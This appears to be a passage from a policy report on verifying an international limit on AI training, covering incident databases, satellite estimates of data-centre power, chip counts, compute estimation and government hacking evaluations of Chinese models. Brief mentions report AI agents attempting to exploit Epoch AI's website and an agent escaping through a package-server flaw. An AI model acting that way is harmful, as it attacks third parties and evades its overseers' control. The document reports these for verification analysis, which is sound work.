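An incident can give a verifier a reason to ask questions. According to the AIID's entry on Hugging Face, the systems involved included a pre-release OpenAI model. Under the reference agreement, China could have read this in July and asked whether the United States had declared the model's training run. The entry doesn't give the training compute, so the model might have been below the threshold, but the question would have been specific and the American government would have had to answer it. None of the filings required by California's law would have given China the same opportunity.

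A verifier can't use many entries even to ask about a declaration, because they don't identify whose model was involved. Allmendinger and colleagues classed 3,828 incidents as misuse or the work of malicious actors, and the entries for 1,706 of them name no developer or deployer. In late October 2026, AI agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of the research group Epoch AI. Epoch published a report but declined to name the models because it hadn't independently verified which ones they were.

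Incident counts are almost no evidence of whether a state is keeping to a limit on training. A state could secretly train a huge model, keep it inside one building and never cause an incident, while a state that declared every run could still have thousands of incidents because its companies have a billion users.

A year without a recorded incident is only weak evidence that a state has no secret model. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the state has one. Suppose also that such a model, used only internally, has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing an incident that reaches a database and can be traced. After a year without such an incident, the verifier's estimate should fall only to about 19 per cent. The 5 per cent is a guess, but a government hiding a model would try hard to keep the true figure low.

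Incidents could show that an agreement's compute threshold is too high, but only if a verifier knew how much compute was used to train each model. Agarwal and Nene's comparison of the fields in the AIID and AIAAIC lists no field for training compute, so a verifier would have to find that figure elsewhere.

### Built for learning

The AIID's stated aim is to learn from experience and prevent bad outcomes, as similar databases do in aviation and computer security. Gaps in the records matter much less for that purpose than for policing a treaty, which the people who run these databases never meant to do. An engineer who reads about one agent escaping through a flaw in a package server can fix the same flaw, even if the database contains only 1 per cent of such escapes.

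Using the databases for enforcement might also make them less reliable. Agarwal and Nene note that submission is voluntary and unrewarded, and that fear already discourages some people from reporting. Aviation addresses this problem by separating confidential reporting from official investigation. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally agrees not to use them to punish people, while official investigators examine crashes under separate powers. If an AIID entry could start a diplomatic dispute, companies would have more reason not to report incidents, and a government could submit dubious reports about its rival.

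This is a good argument against making the databases an official part of the agreement, but a weaker one against reading them. The IAEA uses newspapers and scientific journals, which aren't published for nuclear inspectors, and treats what it finds there as leads to check. A treaty secretariat could do the same with incident reports without asking the editors to change anything. This would be a problem only if a government cited the absence of entries as evidence of good behaviour.

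### The databases and the five tests

The databases have no legal mandate, so an AIID editor who suspects that a company is leaving something out can only search for more articles. Under the laws that do require incident reports, such as those in California and the EU, the reports go to officials and don't have to be published. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's reports go to different bodies, which have no duty to combine them.

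The databases' rules allow Chinese incidents, and the AIID's summer batch includes a robotaxi that hit two pedestrians in Hunan. But an accident inside a Chinese laboratory would probably have to appear in the state-controlled Chinese press first. American newspapers, by contrast, wrote about OpenAI's agents for months. China could therefore learn much more about American developers from these databases than the United States could learn about Chinese ones.

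The databases depend on money and a few people, but unlike the American federal rule, they don't depend on who wins an election. The AIID asks its readers for donations, and losing its lead editor would probably change both the number and the kind of incidents it records. The OECD has a more secure budget, but its monitor relies on an outside news service and a language model. Replacing either could change the counts even if the incidents themselves hadn't changed. The AIID publishes weekly copies of its whole database, so others could preserve the records if it closed, while the OECD monitor lets users download only 100 results at a time.

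Incident databases can add an entry quickly once a story is public. The first OECD entry on Hugging Face has the same date as OpenAI's announcement, and the AIID added its own within three days. China's registries, by comparison, take months to publish a filing. But most of the delay comes before the story is public, as the Medicare case shows, and the databases can't shorten it.

The four databases provide much less independent confirmation than four separate sources would. The MIT tracker copies the AIID, AIAAIC has submitted incidents to the AIID, and all four rely largely on the same news coverage. Even when all four report an incident, their entries may be based on a single company's blog post.

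The victims are a better source of independent evidence. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and published its account before OpenAI said anything, so neither OpenAI nor the American government controlled that account. The Australian government could also examine its own server, but apparently only after OpenAI told it to look.

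## Data centres counted from satellite images and permits

All the sources so far depend on what a company, an official or a journalist reports. A satellite can photograph a large data centre whatever its owner has disclosed, and AI chips produce so much heat that most owners have to put cooling equipment outdoors. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of the largest AI data centres from this equipment. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 sites, all in the United States. A year later Epoch AI covered 96, with 15.1 gigawatts of combined IT power (the electrical power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads).

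### Finding a site

The search for data centres usually starts with text. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media as the main leads. For example, after the New York Times reported that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts sometimes find sites by chance. While looking for a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park, they also found one belonging to Amazon and another to Microsoft.

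Three kinds of equipment distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Cooling units, on the roof or beside the building, are boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, are plain boxes in a row. A substation brings in power from the grid. In the United States it looks like a grey slab covered in metal boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside its own building, with only the cables visible.

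Free images from the EU's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres wide, which is sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Analysts need pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit, and they buy images that sharp from companies such as Airbus and Vantor.

American permits supply much of what the images miss. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so operators normally need a permit for them, which states how many there are and how powerful they are. The application may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Operators often buy enough generators to run the whole site, so the generators' total power gives a second estimate of the site's size. This works less well for the largest new sites, which increasingly have much less backup power than they need at peak demand.

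### From fans to chips

Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the site's power:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

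The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to the computers' power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

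144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 per cent. Some of that cooling serves equipment other than computers. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 MW.

The next step is to convert power into chips:

- Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)
- Performance = chip quantity × operations per second per chip
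- H100-equivalents = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips, and the IT overhead covers other computing equipment in the building. For most non-Nvidia chips, Epoch uses a combined factor of 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts needs 1,740 watts of IT power.

Epoch rarely knows which chips a data centre contains, so it usually infers them from what the owner was acquiring about three months earlier. This guess can matter more than anything in the images. Globaïa (2026), which makes visualisations from Epoch's data, published a copy of the data from September that shows how much the chip type matters. The table combines three sites from that copy with Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

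| Site | Chips assumed or reported | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | Nvidia H20 | 189 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Mostly Huawei Ascend 910C | 476 |
| Microsoft SAT14, Texas (first building) | Nvidia H100 | 683 |
| CoreWeave Dalton, Georgia | Nvidia B300 | 1,151 |

Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre has 169 MW of IT power but only about 32,000 H100-equivalents, because it uses the H20, a weak chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. If Alibaba had filled the site with smuggled B300s instead, the same power would support about 195,000 H100-equivalents, and the roof would look much the same in satellite images.

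### How large the errors are

According to manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch's model predicts. Epoch has not seen errors that large. It obtained the true capacity in two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both. Where Epoch had some other reference figure, the estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. But Epoch tuned the model partly on this reference data, so the model may do worse on sites outside that data.

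Analysis suggests that 80 per cent of Epoch's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site that Epoch puts at 100 MW therefore has about an 80 per cent chance of being between 71 and 140 MW. Epoch gives no similar range for its estimates in H100-equivalents, which must be less certain whenever it has guessed which chips a site uses.

Analysts can catch a bad estimate by checking it against other evidence. When Epoch's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they had six sources on total power, with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147 megawatts.

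A verifier would worry more about the sites missing from Epoch's database. Epoch estimates that by 6 November 2026 the database covered 45 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 78 per cent, so more than half of that capacity is probably missing.

Most of the known sites are American. Globaïa's *The Build-out* counts three Chinese sites among the 86 that Epoch covered in September, and attributes the low number to the limits of what open sources can confirm. By early November, Epoch's directory included at least four: Alibaba's Zhangbei, Huawei's Horinger and Wuhu, and the data centre company VNET's site in Ulanqab. Epoch's sites elsewhere include one in Norway, one in Australia and two in Malaysia, one of which, DayOne Nusajaya, is the fifth largest in the database at 473 MW. Epoch's summary counts sites by American state but not by country.

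Epoch's older database of GPU clusters covers more sites in less detail, with over 500 clusters and supercomputers. It relies mainly on company statements and press reports, so it is weakest in countries where companies say little. Federal Reserve staff (2026) who used Epoch's data treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds. They left China out of a chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

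### When the announcement is wrong

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company statements with satellite images. In April 2025 the builder Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days before the announcement shows that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steel seems to have been nearly finished only around August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but a verifier who relied on the announcement would still have overestimated construction progress by about four months.

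The second case is closer to treaty verification, because investigators compared a legal limit with a count. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis. Aerial photographs taken by April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The photographs that exposed the violation came from a hired aeroplane. A verifier could not fly one over Inner Mongolia without China's permission, so would depend on satellites there.

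The federation's report disputes Heim and Pilz's 2024 view that a site's power use and the number and type of its chips are hard to work out from images. Epoch's results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power, at least where the cooling is visible. They are still right about chip types.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Horinger, on the edge of Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is the best test of whether the method works without American permits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the campus at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power. Its analysts followed the construction building by building:

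| Date | What they saw | Estimated running total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | Land clearing begins in three zones after an official ceremony | None |
| 24 February 2025 | Building 1 is structurally complete, and Building 4 nearly so | None |
| 11 June 2025 | Some of Building 1's fans are turning | 42 MW, 19,000 H100-equivalents |
| 5 March 2026 | Vapour above Building 1; a crane over Building 4, and no vapour | No change |
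| 12 May 2026 | Building 4's fans are turning, with cars parked in front | 87 MW, 41,000 H100-equivalents |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5's fans are turning | 170 MW, 81,000 H100-equivalents |

A still image can show that a fan is turning because many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, which leaves coloured smears on moving objects. At Zhangbei, analysts concluded that some chillers were off because they saw snow in the fan openings, which warm air would have melted.

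Epoch used scattered Chinese documents and its own experience instead of permits. A local government announced that Building 2 had completed an acceptance filing in about late September 2026. Epoch added three months for installing servers and expects the building to open in late December. It had little evidence for Building 6 beyond a construction site, so it averaged the construction times of earlier buildings and a similar one at Wuhu, which gave a date of February 2028. An American permit might have listed the generators and the planned buildings years in advance.

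The estimate of 170 MW also depends on the share of server racks in use, which no satellite could measure. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that four buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW, and that three of them are running. Epoch multiplies the capacity by about 76 per cent, the reported rack occupancy rate across the whole Horinger New Area. This gives 216 MW for the four buildings and 170 MW for the three running ones. If Huawei's racks are full, the running buildings contain about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. Epoch's page cites the local government's announcement as well as the occupancy rate, so Xataka is not quite right that Epoch used no official data.

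Xataka also describes two cross-checks on the 286 MW estimated from the cooling. The substation can deliver 304 MW, which is 6 per cent more, and the backup generators can deliver 230 MW, which is 20 per cent less. This is good evidence that Epoch's estimate of the power supply is roughly right, but it doesn't confirm the number or type of chips inside. Epoch inferred from Huawei's sales that the campus has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.

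With the usual factor of 1.4, the IT power is probably between about 120 and 240 MW. If the guess about the chips is right, that means between 58,000 and 113,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that the central figure fell from 89,000 to 81,000 on 6 November 2026, presumably because the analysts had revised their assumptions. A verifier who read only the totals could have thought that Huawei had removed chips.

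Official data provide a further but weak check. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) gives 146,000 petaflops of AI computing for the whole Horinger zone, which has 62 data centre projects. Epoch estimates 160,000 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic for Huawei's campus alone. Both figures can be right if the official one is in 16-bit arithmetic, in which case Huawei would have a little over half of the zone's total.

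Even the top of the range is small by American standards. The largest site by computing power is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Horinger has 18 per cent of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7 per cent of its computing power, because Ascend chips do less computing per watt. Horinger is about the size of the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024. It may not be China's largest, since Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the site in Ulanqab at 123,000 H100-equivalents and says ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips.

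### What images cannot show

It is often unclear who owns or uses a data centre, because AI companies rent much of their computing power and the contracts are often secret. Epoch therefore grades its claims about owners and users as confident, likely or speculative. Under the reference agreement, the United States could know a building's exact location without knowing which company to ask about it.

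The images also show very little about what the chips are doing. Turning fans show that a building is operating, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. The chips may also be lightly used. Tencent has estimated that average use of AI chips in Chinese computing centres is below 30 per cent, according to Chinese press reports cited by ABC Color. Thermal cameras could help show which buildings are hot, but heat doesn't identify the workload either. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres apart.

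Some buildings have no visible cooling to measure. Epoch AI's cooling model leaves out Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power, but a government that wanted to hide a site would accept higher costs than Amazon would.

Small sites may be the most serious gap in these counts. xAI has 11,000 H100s and about 1,400 older chips in part of a shared building in Atlanta. They draw about 17 MW, and the rooftop cooling also serves other tenants. Business Insider reported the chip counts from documents xAI submitted to a local development authority. Based on the earlier figures, these chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in a little over four months, so a company could break the reference agreement inside a building that looks ordinary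 from above.

Even a huge site is difficult to find without a lead. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports on a Chinese site that would rival the largest American ones in power, but the source didn't disclose its location. At Horinger's ratio of power to chips, filling the site would take at least 500,000 Ascend chips, and Huawei shipped only about 812,000 AI chips last year, so the building may be largely empty. An analyst would have to locate it to check, and according to the federation's report, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

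### How many chips China has, and how many it rents

Researchers can also estimate a country's total from AI chip sales, without locating data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a dataset compiled from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presents a related dataset that divides the chips among large American cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers as a group.

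ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip that Chinese companies can use, by the route through which they got it:

| Route | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
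| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk article, which worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese models need, reached nearly the same total. The agreement is encouraging, but the first article's author would be "shocked" if the number were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude. News of a plot by executives at Supermicro, a server maker, to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

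Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median estimate for smuggling, at 660,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also reports a count, based on customs records and Chinese chip production data, that places about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in China and 72 per cent in the United States. ChinaTalk's figures, excluding rented chips, put China's share at about 9 per cent of the world total it uses. The two methods therefore agree quite well on how much computing power is inside China, though ChinaTalk takes that world total and many of its chip counts from Epoch.

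Nobody has a good estimate of how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk started with known projects, such as a large Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia, that serves ByteDance, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. It asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say. Epoch's datasets don't fill this gap, because its chip ownership data doesn't show who uses the chips and its smuggling estimate excludes foreign cloud computing.

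A ChinaTalk article says Chinese companies probably can't use these chips for large training runs because signals take too long to travel between China and the foreign site. I think a reader who disputed this in the comments is right, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another, and an engineer in Beijing can start the job and wait. The reader considers Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad a bigger obstacle. If the reader is right about the delay, a Chinese developer could train a very large model in Malaysia on chips that every satellite count correctly places in Malaysia. The reference agreement would have to specify which country declares that run.

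### The satellite counts on the five tests

No law requires anyone to help Epoch. American permits are compulsory, but local governments designed them to control things such as pollution and do not always publish them. The lack of a legal duty to help matters less than it would for a registry, because a satellite needs no permission to pass over a country. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites in their 1972 arms control agreements, which banned interference with each other's satellites and deliberate concealment from them. No similar rule covers satellite monitoring of data centres, so a company may legally put a roof over its cooling units.

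Coverage of China is poor but improving. Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei together have about 236,000 H100-equivalents. Even if Wuhu had already reached the 151,000 that Xataka reports as its target for December 2027, the four sites would have only about a fifth of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates are in China, compared with Epoch's 45 per cent for the world as a whole. The counts therefore help China more than the United States, as the incident databases do. But satellite images are equally available for both countries, so more money and analysts would narrow the gap.

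Losing a funder might end Epoch AI's counts, though an election wouldn't. Epoch also sells custom research and advice, and a treaty party would want to know who its donors and clients are before relying on its numbers. Research groups also change their priorities. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* dates the last update of the GPU clusters database to March 2026, while the newer data centre database was still being updated in late November.

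The counts also depend on the companies that supply the images. In March 2025 the US government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to American commercial satellite images, including those of the company now called Vantor. It could put similar pressure on a supplier whose images embarrassed an American developer. Airbus is European and China has its own imaging satellites, so both sides would still have images, but a neutral research group could lose some of its best ones. According to the federation's report, a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. Governments could easily afford that for a few hundred sites, but a small research group might struggle to pay for images of them all every month.

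The counts give early warning of new capacity. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the first land clearing and the first running building. The counts are much worse at tracking what happens afterwards. The images Epoch describes for Horinger have a gap of almost nine months, from June 2025 to March 2026, and Epoch's page dated 6 November relied on images from August. New images every few weeks would fix the delay, but they still wouldn't show when a training run started or ended.

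Satellite images do best on the independent cross-check, since they don't come from the country or company under examination and each government can take its own. The figures analysts derive from them are less independent. Epoch gets its chip types partly from company disclosures, and its data on xAI's chips come from its own analysis of xAI's data centres. Epoch says it excludes such overlaps to avoid circular reasoning. Outside users add fewer independent checks than they seem to, because Globaïa and the Federal Reserve's staff use Epoch's data, and the federation's report was written by someone who worked on Epoch's images as a research fellow.

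Trade statistics are a better independent check because two governments record the same shipments. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference. Neither government compiled its figures for AI verification.

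## Public records of models, training compute and test results

A satellite can show that a data centre is running, but not which model its chips are training. To learn about the model, outsiders have to use what its developer publishes or test it themselves.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Epoch AI, which produced the data centre counts, also keeps a database of AI models. Epoch AI says each record contains details such as the model's training compute, hardware, dataset size and number of parameters (individual weights), with notes on the evidence. If the developer has published the training compute, the database uses that figure. Otherwise, the analysts estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes their two main methods.

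The method they prefer is to count the operations:

Training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

For a language model, an example is a token, which is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and adjusting the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the analysts count only those active parameters.

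The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, comes from a 2017 paper called "Attention Is All You Need". Its larger model had 213 million parameters, and training used batches of 25,000 tokens for 300,000 steps, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. The formula gives:

6 × 2.13 × 10^8 × 7.5 × 10^9 ≈ 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP

Epoch AI goes through the same model layer by layer and gets about 7 × 10^18. The shortcut gives a slightly higher figure because it counts some parameters that are only entries in a table for looking up words, which takes no arithmetic.

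The other method starts from the hardware:

Training compute = chips × time × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice, typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs. OpenAI reported that its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100, an older chip. A V100 performs up to 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

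2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI didn't report the number format or the utilisation, so the analysts assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30 per cent.

When a developer publishes the inputs for both methods of estimating training compute, outsiders can compare the results. DeepSeek did this for V3, which it released in December 2024. Its technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The report also gives 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run, on a version of the H100 made for China. At full 16-bit speed, those hours would have produced 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The two figures agree if utilisation was about 35 per cent, which is normal. This comparison would expose carelessly falsified figures, but a developer could easily invent two numbers that match.

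Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of the 10^26 FLOP that American laws use as their threshold, so a treaty with the same threshold would not have required China to declare the model.

Declarations would also need a rule for models that developers train in stages. Epoch AI records fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) separately from the main training compute total. If a treaty did the same, a developer could stop a run just below the compute threshold, call the rest fine-tuning and declare nothing.

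### When developers stop publishing the inputs

Each record has a confidence rating, which corresponds to a 90 per cent interval. The intervals are wide compared with what a verifier would need:

| Rating | True value probably within a factor of | Range for an estimate of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 10 | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Speculative | about 31 | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 |

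Epoch AI rates an estimate of training compute as "confident" if the developer published nearly everything and the analysts had to guess only the utilisation. It rates its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as "speculative" because it had to rely on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. A verifier with a speculative estimate could be fairly sure a model had passed 10^26 FLOP only if the estimate was above about 3 × 10^27.

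If there are no usable reports about a model's hardware or data, analysts can estimate its training compute from its test scores. They use models whose training compute is known to fit a curve relating compute to scores on each test, then read off the compute that would explain the other model's scores. This works best among models with similarly efficient algorithms. It would be risky as the basis for an accusation, because a developer with better algorithms, or one that trained its model on a stronger model's answers, would appear to have used more compute than it did.

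### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have measured how much developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its flagship model. The questions cover how the company built the model, the model itself, and how people use it. Two researchers score each answer separately and then settle their disagreements. In 2025 they disagreed on about a tenth of the answers. Companies see their scores before publication and can respond with more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points in 2025.

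| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers collected what was public | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled the other six | 41 | 95 |

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 overstates the decline in transparency. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same in 2025, and several others became stricter. The index also added companies that had never taken part, including xAI, which scored 14. But part of the decline is real. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that 74 per cent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with only 30 per cent in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously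 shared. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model, but gave no figure for its new model in 2025.

Nine of the questions concern compute, and the answers are discouraging for a verifier. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute for their final training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic answered none of the nine for o3 and Claude 4. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

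IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but its model was small. IBM put the cost of the final pre-training run at $2 million, while a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. The best figures are therefore for models too small for any treaty to limit.

The 2025 edition was the first to include Chinese companies. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. DeepSeek ranked third on compute because it disclosed its hardware and training time. It revealed more about its compute than any of the large American laboratories did. None of the Chinese companies the team contacted submitted a report. Baidu and 01.AI declined, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) did not reply.

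The index measures disclosure, so a high score also doesn't mean that the answers are true. A company can earn a point by explaining that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it. The EU's documentation rules cover some of the same facts and carry fines for false answers, but the Commission receives those answers in confidence.

### Sixty reports that nobody checks

In 2023, the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD runs a public questionnaire for organisations that want to show they follow the code. According to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the questions follow the code's 11 actions and cover practices such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. The OECD introduced the questionnaire in February 2025 and revised it in June 2026. It invites organisations to update their reports every year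 (OECD, 2026).

By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports, 35 of them that year. Of those 35, French organisations filed ten and Japanese organisations filed eight. Participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. Amazon filed a report in October 2025 but had not updated it a year later.

No Chinese organisation has filed a report. Chinese organisations may be ineligible, because the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires participants to be based in an eligible jurisdiction.

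Under the pilot's rules, OECD staff confirm that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links. Nobody checks whether the answers are true; the organisation itself attests that they are accurate. The OECD can remove an organisation that gave false information, but somebody else would probably have to discover it first. Even if every answer were true, a verifier would learn how a company manages risk but not how large its training runs are.

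### Testing a model without asking its maker

Z.ai did not reply to the transparency researchers in 2025, but two governments still tested its model in 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on servers it rented. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that it never used Z.ai's own service. Z.ai therefore could not refuse the tests, watch them, or substitute a different model.

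CAISI first repeated two of Z.ai's published tests of GLM-5.2 to check that it had set the model up properly, and got matching results. It then ran its own tests and found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro that July. One set of tests had 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. Another was a simulated attack on a company network, in 32 steps that the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The lags in the table show how much earlier the closed model with similar results came out.

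| Tester | Model | Skill | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Overall | GPT-5 | 8 months |

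On the network attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it was released. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open models' overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It adds that the tests probably underestimate the open models slightly, because the institute made no special effort to maximize their performance.

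The testers agree fairly well about GLM-5.2. CAISI found its hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. The private evaluator Irregular reached much the same conclusion in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, although GLM-5.2 completed none of Irregular's longest and hardest challenges.

DeepSeek rated V4-Pro more favourably than the government did. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model roughly matched American models about two months old. CAISI (2026), which picked its tests before seeing any results, put the lag at eight months. V4-Pro trailed the American models most on tests whose questions are not public. It scored 74 per cent to Claude Opus 4.6's 79 on a public programming test, but 44 to 60 on a private one that CAISI wrote. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models for public tests, on purpose or by accident.

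Scores also depend on how testers run the model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 per cent worse at mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench, a public hacking test, in CAISI's own report and 24 per cent in a joint report with the British later that month. Such differences are easier to resolve for an open model, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can rerun a public test.

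### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Testers lose most of this freedom without the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights later that month. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model in the meantime, but could run only some of their hacking tests because of the way it was hosted (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on one test with 41 tasks, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed.

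The institutes were able to use Kimi K3 before its weights came out, but a foreign tester cannot test a model that its developer keeps for internal use or that a government trains in secret. A state that broke the reference agreement would have good reason not to publish the resulting model.

Even testers who have the weights can't work out the training compute, because the weights don't show how many tokens the developer used, and training on more tokens doesn't make the files larger. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP on 15 trillion tokens, well below 10^26, but more than 10^26 on 170 trillion tokens.

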